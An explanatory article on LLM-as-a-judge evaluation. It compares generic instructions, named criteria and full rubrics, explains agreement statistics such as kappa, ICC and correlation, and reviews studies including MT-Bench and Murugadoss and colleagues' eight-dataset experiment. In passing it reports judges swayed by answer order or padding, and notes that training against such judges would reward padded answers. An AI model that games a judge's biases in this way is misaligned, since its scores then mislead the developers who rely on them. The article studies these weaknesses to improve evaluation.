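# Whether strong language models can judge outputs without detailed grading rubrics

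## What is judging without a detailed rubric?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People mostly use these models to write, but they also use them to grade text, usually text from another model. A model that grades is called a judge, and researchers call the practice LLM-as-a-judge. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes it as the default way to evaluate generated text at scale. People use model judges because simple programs can check whether code passes its tests but not whether a summary is good, and human readers are slow and expensive.

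A language model can judge an output using a detailed rubric or just a one-sentence instruction to score it. A rubric is a written grading standard that lists what to look for and what earns each score. In some experiments, a strong model agreed with human graders almost as well when it was told only to rate the quality, though the usual advice is to provide a rubric.

### Scoring and comparing

Two common ways to judge outputs are scoring and pairwise comparison. In scoring, the judge sees one output and returns a number, often from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses both and describes the trade-off. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs for every question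 and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring requires fewer judgments, but scores can miss small differences and may shift with a different judge.

Comparison has its own weakness, because the verdict can depend on which answer the judge sees first. Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in only 24%. They therefore ran every comparison twice and counted a win only when the same answer won in both orders. They counted everything else as a tie, so a tie in their results can mean that the verdict changed with the order.

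### From no prompt to a checklist

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, arranged instructions in four steps, from no prompt at all to a full rubric. Later practice adds a fifth, the checklist written for a single question. An invented example shows the differences. Suppose someone asks a model for a three-sentence story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter, and gets this:

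Marta had kept the lighthouse for thirty years when the first letter came. It was in her own handwriting and bore next week's date. She burned it, ate her supper, and rowed to the mainland to buy a stamp.

The table gives, for each step, the instruction that would go with the request and the story. The three middle rows adapt the prompts of Murugadoss and colleagues, whose example criterion was "logicality".

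| Step | Instruction to the judge |
|---|---|
| No prompt | None. A program computes how predictable the story is to the model. |
| Generic instruction | Evaluate the quality of the response. Give a score from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). |
| Named criterion | Evaluate the response for logicality. Give a score from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). |
| Full rubric | Evaluate the response for logicality, meaning how far the story fits common sense. 1: absurd throughout. 2: mostly absurd, though one or two things make sense. 3: roughly makes sense. 4: makes sense apart from one or two things. 5: makes sense throughout. |
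| Checklist | Answer yes or no to each. Is the story exactly three sentences long? Is the main character a lighthouse keeper? Does the keeper's reaction to the letter make sense? |

Without a judging prompt, the model gives no verdict. It only assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of one), given the request and the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number, $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the i-th of N tokens. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Perplexity is low when the model assigns the tokens high probabilities, and the researcher treats this as a sign of quality.

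With a generic instruction, the judge applies its own idea of quality. It might give Marta's story a 5 for the prose, or a 3 because a letter arriving from next week is impossible. An instruction to score logicality specifies which quality counts but not what logicality covers, since a letter from the future is normal in a ghost story. The full rubric comes close to settling that too. Under it, the judge counts the letter as one thing that defies common sense, and perhaps the stamp as another, and gives the story a 4.

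The checklist, by contrast, applies only to this story. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call such items atomic, meaning that the judge decides whether something is true, not how much of it there is. Items usually carry weights. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) define the score as the total weight of the items that the output satisfies, divided by the total of all positive weights. If the three questions about Marta weigh 2, 2 and 1, and the judge answers no only to the last, the story scores 4/5, or 0.8.

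Each step adds a different kind of information, which makes the steps harder to compare. If human graders rate logicality while the judge rates general quality, some of their disagreement comes from answering different questions. Naming the criterion, which takes one word, removes that part of the disagreement.

How detailed a judge's instructions are is also separate from the form of its answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a judge a list of criteria specific to each question. In one version, the judge checked the criteria one at a time and a formula added up the results. In the other, it read the whole list and returned a single rating from 1 to 10. Both versions use a detailed rubric, although in the second the judge gives an overall score, as it would with a generic instruction.

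A reference answer is a separate kind of help that one can add at any step. It is a correct or model answer that the judge sees beside the output, and it shows what a good answer contains without giving grading instructions. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. Under the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference answer, it did so in 3. The reference was GPT-4's own solution, produced beforehand without seeing the other answers. A rubric can also include information from a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write most of their rubrics from reference answers, so a judge that reads such a rubric also learns a good deal about the right answer.

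### The MT-Bench result and the turn to rubrics

The idea that a strong model can judge without a rubric goes back largely to Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to coding, and had six models answer them. They then collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. In their short standard prompt, they asked the judge model to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but did not define them. Naming these criteria gave the judge slightly more guidance than a generic instruction would, but far less than a rubric.

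On answers to the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. GPT-4 also matched the human votes 85% of the time when it scored each answer separately and the higher score counted as a win. Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 has "a relatively stable internal rubric".

The headline figure excludes ties, which make up more than a third of the votes and include every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with one another 63% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. GPT-4 still agrees with a human about as often as a second human does, but that level of agreement is much less impressive. The comparisons were also easier than many that people now ask judges to make. The six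 models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training for conversation, and agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

A newer judge agreed with users less often. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better reply. GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4% of single-turn questions. It picked the same winner as the user 2,298 times and the opposite one 1,102 times, so they agreed in about two thirds of the cases where both named a winner. The corresponding figure for GPT-4 on Arena votes in 2023 was 87%. The two studies used different questions, prompts and competing models, so the lower figure doesn't show that judges got worse. More likely, the competing models have become harder to tell apart.

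Meanwhile, practice moved toward more detailed grading. Chen and colleagues trace the change from the overall verdicts of 2023 to explicit criteria, and then to rubrics as a source of rewards in training. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also notes a growing emphasis on grading with rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch give several reasons for splitting a grade into separate criteria. One is that a judge who assesses several qualities at once tends to blur them together. If that is right, a rubric should bring the judge closer to human graders. Another reason is that separate criteria help with diagnosis. A developer who learns that a model fails on one criterion knows what to fix, but an overall 6 out of 10 is little help. Rubrics would still be useful for diagnosis even if they had no effect on agreement with humans.

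### What is at stake

Good rubrics take expert time. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 usable rubrics for grading medical notes, or 17.7 minutes each. At $100 an hour, that is about $29.50 per rubric. A model wrote comparable rubrics for about two cents each. Legal work cost more. For *LexRubric* (2026), a test of 872 open-ended legal questions, three experts worked on every question and each received $44 to $74 for it. The total was about $154,000, or $177 per question, though this also paid for a reference answer. The largest effort of this kind that Chen and colleagues describe is HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria to cover 5,000 medical conversations. If a one-sentence instruction worked as well, most of this expense would be unnecessary.

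The harm a bad judge does depends on how it is used. When a judge is used to compare models, a mistaken verdict may put a model in the wrong place on a ranking. In training, a model typically writes several responses to the same request, the judge scores each, and the training procedure makes responses like the better-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of requests, this pushes the model toward whatever the judge favors. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that even small systematic biases can grow in this loop. A preference for longer answers is an obvious candidate. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating list items in other words, and GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 wrongly preferred the padded versions 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Training a model against either of the weaker judges would tend to reward padding.

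AI companies train models this way. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek used rubric-guided data for tasks that are hard to verify, and the model being trained also served as the judge.

Gunjal and colleagues tested how a judge's instructions affect a model trained on its scores. They trained a small model on scores from GPT-4o-mini and then tested it on HealthBench. The trained model scored 23.9% when the judge gave plain ratings from 1 to 10, 31.7% when the judge also had a reference answer, and 34.8% when it had rubrics written by physicians. The 10.9-point gap between plain ratings and rubrics is large, but it does not show that a strong judge needs a rubric, because GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model. HealthBench also grades with physicians' rubrics, so training with such rubrics rewarded the model for something very close to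 the test itself.

### Two claims that people confuse

Much of the disagreement about short instructions comes from confusing two claims, that a detailed rubric adds little to a strong judge's agreement with humans and that this agreement is high enough to rely on. Either can be true without the other. A judge may agree with humans only moderately whether or not it has a rubric, so its verdicts are unreliable even though the rubric can be dropped. A judge may also agree closely with humans, but only because of the rubric.

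*Evaluating the Evaluator* illustrates the first situation. GPT-4 Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.468 with human scores when it was given only the name of the criterion, and 0.469 when it was given the full rubric, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The rubric added almost nothing, but both correlations are only moderate. Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 reaches a high level of agreement without detailed instructions, but these results support only the claim that detailed instructions add little.

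Results from newer judges don't settle the second claim either. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of overall preferences. Its kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. That may be enough to choose between two models after hundreds of comparisons, provided the errors don't all favor the same one, but it is weak support for any single verdict.

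Training with a more accurate judge also does not always produce a better model. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using a judge that either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Yet the models trained on the ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because true-or-false verdicts often gave several responses the same reward, and a model trained this way learns nothing from ties.

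## How is agreement with human graders measured?

Researchers measure how well a judge agrees with people by having both grade the same outputs, then summarizing the agreement between the two sets of grades as a single number. They use several such measures, and the same judge can score well on one and poorly on another.

Suppose human graders give eight essays the scores 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 on a five-point scale, and a judge scores each essay one point higher, at 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The judge ranks the essays in the same order as the humans but never gives the same score. A teacher could rely on the judge to find the two best essays, but not to pass every essay with a 3 or higher, because six essays would pass instead of four.

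### Agreement and chance

Percent agreement is the share of outputs to which the judge and the human give the same score. In the example, it is 0%. Adjacent agreement also counts scores that are one point apart, which raises the figure to 100%. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, reports both measures.

Neither version allows for luck, although two graders who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

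$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_k q_k$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, $p_k$ is the share of outputs to which the humans gave score k, and $q_k$ is the judge's share for the same score. The sum $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their mix of scores but assigned them at random. In the example, both graders use the scores 2, 3 and 4, each for a quarter of the essays, so $p_e = 3 \times \frac{1}{16} = 0.1875$ and kappa is $(0 - 0.1875)/(1 - 0.1875)$, or about -0.23. This is worse than random scoring, even though the judge ranks the essays perfectly, because plain kappa ignores the size of a miss. It treats a 2 in place of a 1 the same as a 5 in place of a 1.

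Quadratic weighted kappa takes the size into account by squaring it. With $x_i$ for the human score of essay i and $y_i$ for the judge's, it is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2}{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_a \sum_b (x_a - y_b)^2}$$

The numerator is the average squared gap between the human and judge scores for the same essay, which is 1. The denominator is the average squared gap when every human score is paired with every judge score, regardless of essay, which is 3.5. The result is 1 - 1/3.5, or about 0.71. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* cites a convention that values above 0.70 are acceptable for automated scoring, so this judge would pass even though it never gave the same score as the human.

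### Correlation and its relatives

Correlation leaves out the level of the scores altogether. Pearson's version compares each score with the average of the grader who gave it:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

If a judge scores every output one point higher than the human graders do, Pearson's r is still 1, because the judge's average also rises by one point. Doubling every score would not change r either. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores, so it ignores how far apart the scores are. Kendall's tau takes every pair of outputs and subtracts the share that the judge and the graders put in opposite orders from the share that they put in the same order, with an adjustment for ties. Both equal 1 when the judge is always one point higher. *Agreement Between Large Language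 Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, therefore treats correlations as measures of association, which can be high when actual agreement is low.

Two more statistics come from fields that have long had to compare human graders. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders and with missing grades:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between grades of the same output, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two grades in the whole pool. The researcher has to choose how to measure the disagreement between two grades. If it is the squared difference between the scores, the eight essays give an alpha of 1 - 1/3.2, or 0.69. If all unequal scores count as equally far apart, the same data give -0.20, so an alpha means little unless the reader knows which measure was used. Alpha also treats all graders as interchangeable,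 including the human, which makes it a natural choice for measuring how well judges agree with one another rather than how well they agree with people.

The intraclass correlation is a ratio of variances. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it as the variance that comes from real differences between the things measured, divided by the total variance. It has two main forms:

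$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_v^2}, \qquad \text{absolute agreement} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2}$$

The three variances come from differences between essays ($\sigma_r^2$), constant differences between graders ($\sigma_c^2$) and random error ($\sigma_v^2$). Their estimates in the example are 1.43, 0.5 and 0, so consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.74. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when they differ, because the gap is a sign of constant bias.

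A second invented judge fails in the opposite way. It matches the human score exactly on six of the eight essays, but gives a 4 to one of the worst and a 1 to one of the best.

| Statistic | Judge one point too high | Judge with two bad misses | What the statistic ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 75% | Luck, and the size of a miss |
| Cohen's kappa | -0.23 | 0.67 | The size of a miss |
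| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.10 | How often the scores match exactly |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.10 | A shifted or stretched scale |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.10 | The same, and the distance between scores |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared gaps) | 0.69 | 0.16 | Which grader is the human |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1 | 0.10 | A constant shift |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.74 | 0.11 | Whether a gap is constant or random |

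Percent agreement and plain kappa favor the second judge, and everything else favors the first.

### Ranking well on a different scale

A generic instruction leaves the judge to decide how good an output must be to get a 3, so a strong judge may rank outputs well and still score them higher or lower than people do. The level descriptions in a full rubric are meant to prevent this, but a study that reports only correlations can't detect whether they do. Murugadoss and colleagues found nearly equal correlations with and without the full rubric. That result is compatible with a rubric that did nothing, and also with one that moved GPT-4 Turbo's scores closer to the human level without changing their order.

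Even with a rubric, a model may use the rating scale differently from the reference. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, grade 100 chatbot conversations against a rubric and compared its grades with synthetic reference labels. On the four criteria with ordered levels, it matched the reference level 38% to 58% of the time and came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. The Spearman correlations were between 0.70 and 0.79. Its overall scores were also too high on average.

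A constant shift is easy to detect from the mean signed error, the average of the judge's score minus the human score. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports this error and counts a judge as well aligned only if it is near 0 and quadratic weighted kappa is near 1. For the eight essays, the mean signed error is +1, and subtracting one point from each of the judge's scores gives perfect agreement. A developer needs some human grades to know how much to subtract, but a few dozen graded examples may cost far less than a rubric. The correction would not help the judge with two bad misses, because its mean signed error is already 0.

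### When most outputs deserve the same grade

Percent agreement can be misleading when most outputs receive the same verdict. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two judges on 100 outputs, 90 of which are flawed. The first judge fails every output without reading it. It agrees with the human graders 90% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. The second judge passes five of the ten good outputs and fails everything else. Its agreement is 95%, only five points higher, but its kappa is 0.64. One verdict often dominates in safety testing, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found cases in which judges' verdicts overlapped heavily while their chance-corrected agreement was near zero or negative.

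Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the difference between percentage agreement and kappa for 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026. On the human votes of MT-Bench, a judge with about 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the drop to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If each of the two answers wins half the time, chance produces 50% agreement, and 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, which their percentage excludes and their kappa apparently includes.

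Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the share of good outputs in the dataset as well as on the judge's accuracy. A judge that correctly grades 90% of good outputs and 90% of flawed ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the outputs are good, 0.59 if a tenth are good, and 0.24 if one in fifty is good. One therefore can't compare kappas from datasets with different mixes of good and flawed outputs.

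Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a statistic that doesn't depend on the mix. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of positive cases that the judge catches and the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. The judge that fails everything gets 50%, the same as a coin. Their main argument concerns comparisons between models. If two models really differ in how often they break a rule, the judge will on average report that difference multiplied by

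$$J = \text{share caught} + \text{share cleared} - 1$$

In one case, 8.3% of 1,000 outputs broke a rule. Judge A caught 76% of these and cleared 85% of the others, while judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B is more accurate overall, at 90% against 85%. But a true difference of 10 points between two models' violation rates shows up as 6.1 points with A and only 4.9 with B. A's advantage is smaller than these figures suggest, because A also flags more harmless outputs, which makes its counts noisier. At that rate of violations, the two judges would need almost the same number of outputs to detect a given difference.

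The same two rates can be used to correct a model's score. If a judge passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, a model will score 55% when half of its outputs are good. Someone who knows both rates can work back from 55% to 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a correction of this kind that estimates the rates from a human-graded sample and includes that sample's uncertainty in the result.

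### High agreement, wrong scores

An early study, *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), showed how much percent agreement can hide even on an easy task. Eleven language models and two string-matching programs marked the answers that nine models gave to 400 trivia questions. Several models, including GPT-4 Turbo, were both judges and test-takers. The judges saw reference answers and had only to say "correct" or "incorrect". Human markers found this easy and matched their own majority vote 98.5% of the time. Most of the judges also had high percent agreement. Llama-3 8B, a small open model, was well above 80%, but it scored only 0.59 on Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that calculates chance agreement from the two graders' pooled marks.

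Thakur and colleagues then compared the total scores that judges and humans gave the nine models. They report that even judges with more than 90% agreement could be more than 10 points off. This can't happen on a single model's answers, since each disagreement changes the score by only one answer, so the 90% is presumably an average over several models. Agreement is a poor guide to scores because it doesn't measure the direction of the errors. A judge that gets 10 answers in 100 wrong will give a score 10 points too high if it always errs by accepting bad answers, but exactly the right score if half of its errors go the other way. Where Scott's pi was above 0.80, the gaps were at most 5 points.

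Judges could rank the nine models accurately with much lower agreement on individual answers. A program that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response had a pi of 0.64, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. Mistral 7B, another small model, reached 0.98 with a pi of 0.66. Their errors were consistent enough to preserve the order, as in the eight essays. The models were also fairly easy to rank because they differed widely in ability, from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo.

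The experiment also varied the judges' instructions, from a 45-token prompt with no guidelines to a 301-token prompt with guidelines and examples. Longer prompts slightly raised agreement with humans for the three best judges (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B) but lowered it for the weaker judges. This is early support for short instructions, but only for checking answers against a key.

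### When all outputs are about equally good

Reliability statistics and ordinary correlations also fall when the outputs are closer in quality, even if the judge's error stays the same. Suppose a judge's scores contain random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the true quality of the outputs has a standard deviation of 1.5, the error variance is 0.25 and the quality variance is 2.25, so the intraclass correlation is 2.25/2.5, or 0.90. If the same judge grades outputs from a single strong model, whose quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the intraclass correlation is 0.25/0.5, or 0.50.

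*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) discusses a study that treated any model with a reliability below 0.7 as basically unfit to grade. By that rule, the same hypothetical judge would be fit to grade the first set of outputs but unfit to grade the second, so low reliability isn't necessarily the judge's fault.

A correlation of 0.8 with a rubric in one study and 0.5 with a short instruction in another is not evidence that the rubric works better, because the two instructions have to be tested on the same outputs. Judges may also appear to get worse as the models they grade get better, simply because the remaining differences between outputs are small.

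### Human agreement as the yardstick

Most open-ended tasks have no answer key, so human judgments are the closest thing to correct grades. Because people disagree with one another, a judge's agreement with human graders is usually compared with how well two humans agree. Formal tests of whether a judge may replace a human grader start from the same comparison. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), three people graded each of 1,994 items, and the average kappa between two of them was 0.80. Of 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores, but only 27 of those also passed a comparison with the human kappas.

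The low kappas on MT-Bench look different when compared with how often human voters agree with each other. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, voters agreed 63% of the time with ties counted. Correcting for the 33% agreement expected from random choice gives (63 - 33)/(100 - 33), or about 0.45. The 21 judges tested by Norman and colleagues had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, so most of them agreed with the human votes roughly as well as another voter would. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, the same judges ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. MT-Bench can't separate strong judges well because its voters don't agree with each other enough.

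Human agreement isn't a ceiling, though. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) had three readers score the same 30 Korean essays. For organization, the intraclass correlation was 0.62 for a single reader and 0.83 for the average of all three, since random errors partly cancel in an average. The general formula for k readers is

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}_1}$$

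If all of the readers' disagreement were random error, a judge whose scores always matched the true quality would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.62}$, or 0.79, with one reader and $\sqrt{0.83}$, or 0.91, with the average of three. Both are well above the 0.62 correlation between two readers. A judge can therefore agree with humans more than they agree among themselves just by having less random error, which may be why GPT-4 did so on MT-Bench. For the same reason, a study shouldn't compare the judge with an average of several people while comparing people with each other one at a time, because the average is easier to match.

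Some disagreement between graders is caused by gaps in the grading rules rather than by random error. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners graded the same 15 exam answers, and their average weighted kappa was only 0.47. Most of the disagreement came from three answers on a point that the grading regulations don't cover. Without those three, the examiners' alpha was 0.73. A more detailed rubric could settle such cases, but only once someone decides what the rule should be. Until then, neither an LLM judge nor another examiner could grade them correctly.

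Graders can also disagree for reasons other than a missing rule. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental health experts rated AI responses with a pooled intraclass correlation of 0.27, meaning that only about a quarter of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the responses. They disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, and their disagreement was systematic because they worked from different clinical frameworks. Averaging their ratings produces a score that perhaps none of them would defend, so we learn little from a judge's agreement with it. A rubric could make the judge follow one framework, which would probably raise its agreement with the experts who hold that framework, but choosing one framework would mean taking a side in a professional dispute.

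A single grader may consider more than one rating reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that studies usually make each grader choose one rating and then merge the choices into one "gold" label per item. A judge that gives another rating counts as wrong, even if the same graders would have accepted that rating.

### What a study should report

Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 papers on model judges and found that they almost never presented their handling of ties, invalid outputs and refusals to answer as a deliberate choice. They propose a checklist of eleven reporting practices. The first is to name the type of grade before choosing a statistic. Scores from 1 to 5 need weighted kappa or a similar statistic, while for continuous scores Pearson, Spearman and Kendall measure different things and may all be useful. For yes/no verdicts, these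 three correlations are always equal, so reporting all three gives no more evidence than reporting one. Cohen's kappa adds information because it is lower than the correlation whenever the judge gives yes verdicts more or less often than the humans do, provided that agreement is better than chance.

For yes/no verdicts, the checklist also includes the full table of errors. Accuracy and kappa stay the same if the counts of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs are swapped, so neither shows whether a judge is too lenient or too strict, which a developer needs to know to fix it.

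The same verdicts can give different agreement figures, depending on how researchers analyse them. If judges and humans can both answer "cannot assess", researchers may drop those cases, count them as "no" or keep them as a third category. In a 100-item example from Rao and Callison-Burch, the three methods give agreement of 71%, 70% and 60%. How researchers combine criteria matters even more. If a judge has a kappa of 0.9 on a common, easy criterion and 0.2 on a rare, hard one, pooling all the verdicts gives about 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. The pooled figure makes a checklist look reliable even if the judge fails on the one item that needs expertise.

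Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, followed the checklist in an experiment with five judges. To measure agreement with human graders, they reported Kendall's tau for ratings of news summaries, Spearman's correlation for dialogue, and an accuracy measure that weighs both verdicts equally for yes/no medical criteria. They used alpha only for agreement among the judges. They warn that physicians show limited agreement with one another on HealthBench, the source of the medical criteria. The checklist doesn't solve this problem because it is based on the assumption that the human grades are reliable. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that this assumption is shaky for subjective, open-ended tasks, which are the tasks people use model judges for most.

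## How much does a detailed rubric add when the task is ordinary writing?

A detailed rubric usually adds little when the output is a summary, a chat reply or a student essay, once the judge knows which quality to rate. The evidence comes from a few experiments that gave the same judges the same texts with longer and shorter instructions. Most of those judges date from 2024. Some of the gains from rubrics may come from the judge using the rating scale differently rather than reading the text better.

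### Three prompts and eight datasets

The broadest of these experiments, by Murugadoss and colleagues (AAAI 2025), used eight public datasets of human-graded texts. SummEval and InstruSum contain news summaries, OpinSummEval contains summaries of reviews, TopicalChat contains conversations, and Hanna and TheNextChapter contain stories. The other two go beyond ordinary writing. Roscoe contains step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems, and Flask contains answers to a mix of knowledge and problem-solving tasks.

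Together, the datasets have human grades on 34 criteria, which the researchers sorted into four groups. Content criteria cover how well a text presents its material, including its fluency. Engagement covers qualities such as surprise and empathy, integrity covers logic and consistency, and relevance covers how closely the text follows the task.

The judge received a description of the task and one output, with no reference answer, and returned a score from 1 to 5. Its prompt contained a generic instruction, a named criterion or a full rubric, as in the lighthouse example. The full rubric came from the dataset's grading guidelines, which the human graders had also used, so the comparison should favor the full rubric.

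Each judge scored every output 20 times with a little randomness, and the researchers averaged the scores. Averaging removes some random error and produces values such as 3.4, which separate outputs that would otherwise tie. A developer who scores each output only once will probably get somewhat lower correlations than the ones below. Those correlations are averages over all the criteria.

| Judge | Generic instruction | Named criterion | Full rubric | Change from name to rubric |
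|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | +0.001 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | +0.003 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | +0.018 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | -0.033 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | +0.058 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | +0.052 |

GPT-4 Turbo gained 0.054 from the name of the criterion and 0.001 from the rest of the rubric. Across the six judges, the name added 0.037 on average and the rest of the rubric less than 0.02. Much of the gain from the name probably comes just from having the judge answer the same question as the human graders.

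The two smallest judges, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, gained more than 0.05 from the full rubric, which suggests that a rubric can make up for a weak judge's poorer understanding of a criterion. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was only slightly better than Llama 3 8B when given just the criterion's name, gained almost nothing from the rubric, and Phi-3 got worse. Murugadoss and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise.

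They also tested Prometheus-2, a model trained specifically to grade with rubrics, but that training was not enough by itself to make it agree with people. It reached only 0.266 with the full rubric, lower than any other judge, and did so badly with the two shorter prompts that the researchers left those results out.

### Where the rubric helped

Each judge's average hides large differences between kinds of text. The next table shows the correlation for each dataset, averaged over the judges.

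| Dataset | Texts | Generic instruction | Named criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheNextChapter | Stories | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 |
| Hanna | Stories | 0.232 | 0.262 | 0.318 |
| Roscoe | Reasoning steps | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 |
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| TopicalChat | Conversations | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| Flask | Mixed tasks | 0.365 | 0.409 | 0.408 |
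| InstruSum | News summaries | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| OpinSummEval | Review summaries | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.328 |

Providing the full rubric instead of only the criterion's name raised the correlation by 0.04 to 0.07 on the stories and the reasoning steps, but changed it by less than 0.015 on the other five datasets. Among the types of criteria, the correlation rose most for engagement.

A likely reason is that some names are clearer than others. "Fluency" means much the same to a judge as to a human grader, and its correlation was 0.31 under all three prompts. "Surprise" and "relatedness" are more ambiguous. Without the definition, a judge could take "relatedness" to mean either how well a story's events fit together or how well the story fits its opening prompt. In Roscoe, the graders looked for specific faults, such as a missing step, and a description of the fault gives the judge something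 to search for.

On some content criteria, the judges' scores correlated less well with human grades when they had a full rubric than when they had only the criterion's name. The correlation for insightfulness rose from 0.327 to 0.444 with the name, then fell to 0.339 with the rubric. Harmlessness shows the largest gain in the study, from 0.486 to 0.749 with the name and 0.928 with the rubric, but this is weak evidence because perplexity, with no prompt at all, had a correlation of exactly 1 with the human grades for harmlessness. That is hard to explain unless very few examples had such a grade.

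These dataset averages include the weak judges, so they don't show that GPT-4 Turbo needed a rubric for stories. Its overall correlation was the same with only the criterion's name as with the full rubric. If it gained on stories, it must have lost about as much elsewhere. For example, its correlation on groundedness, a criterion for conversations, fell from 0.365 to 0.318 with the full rubric.

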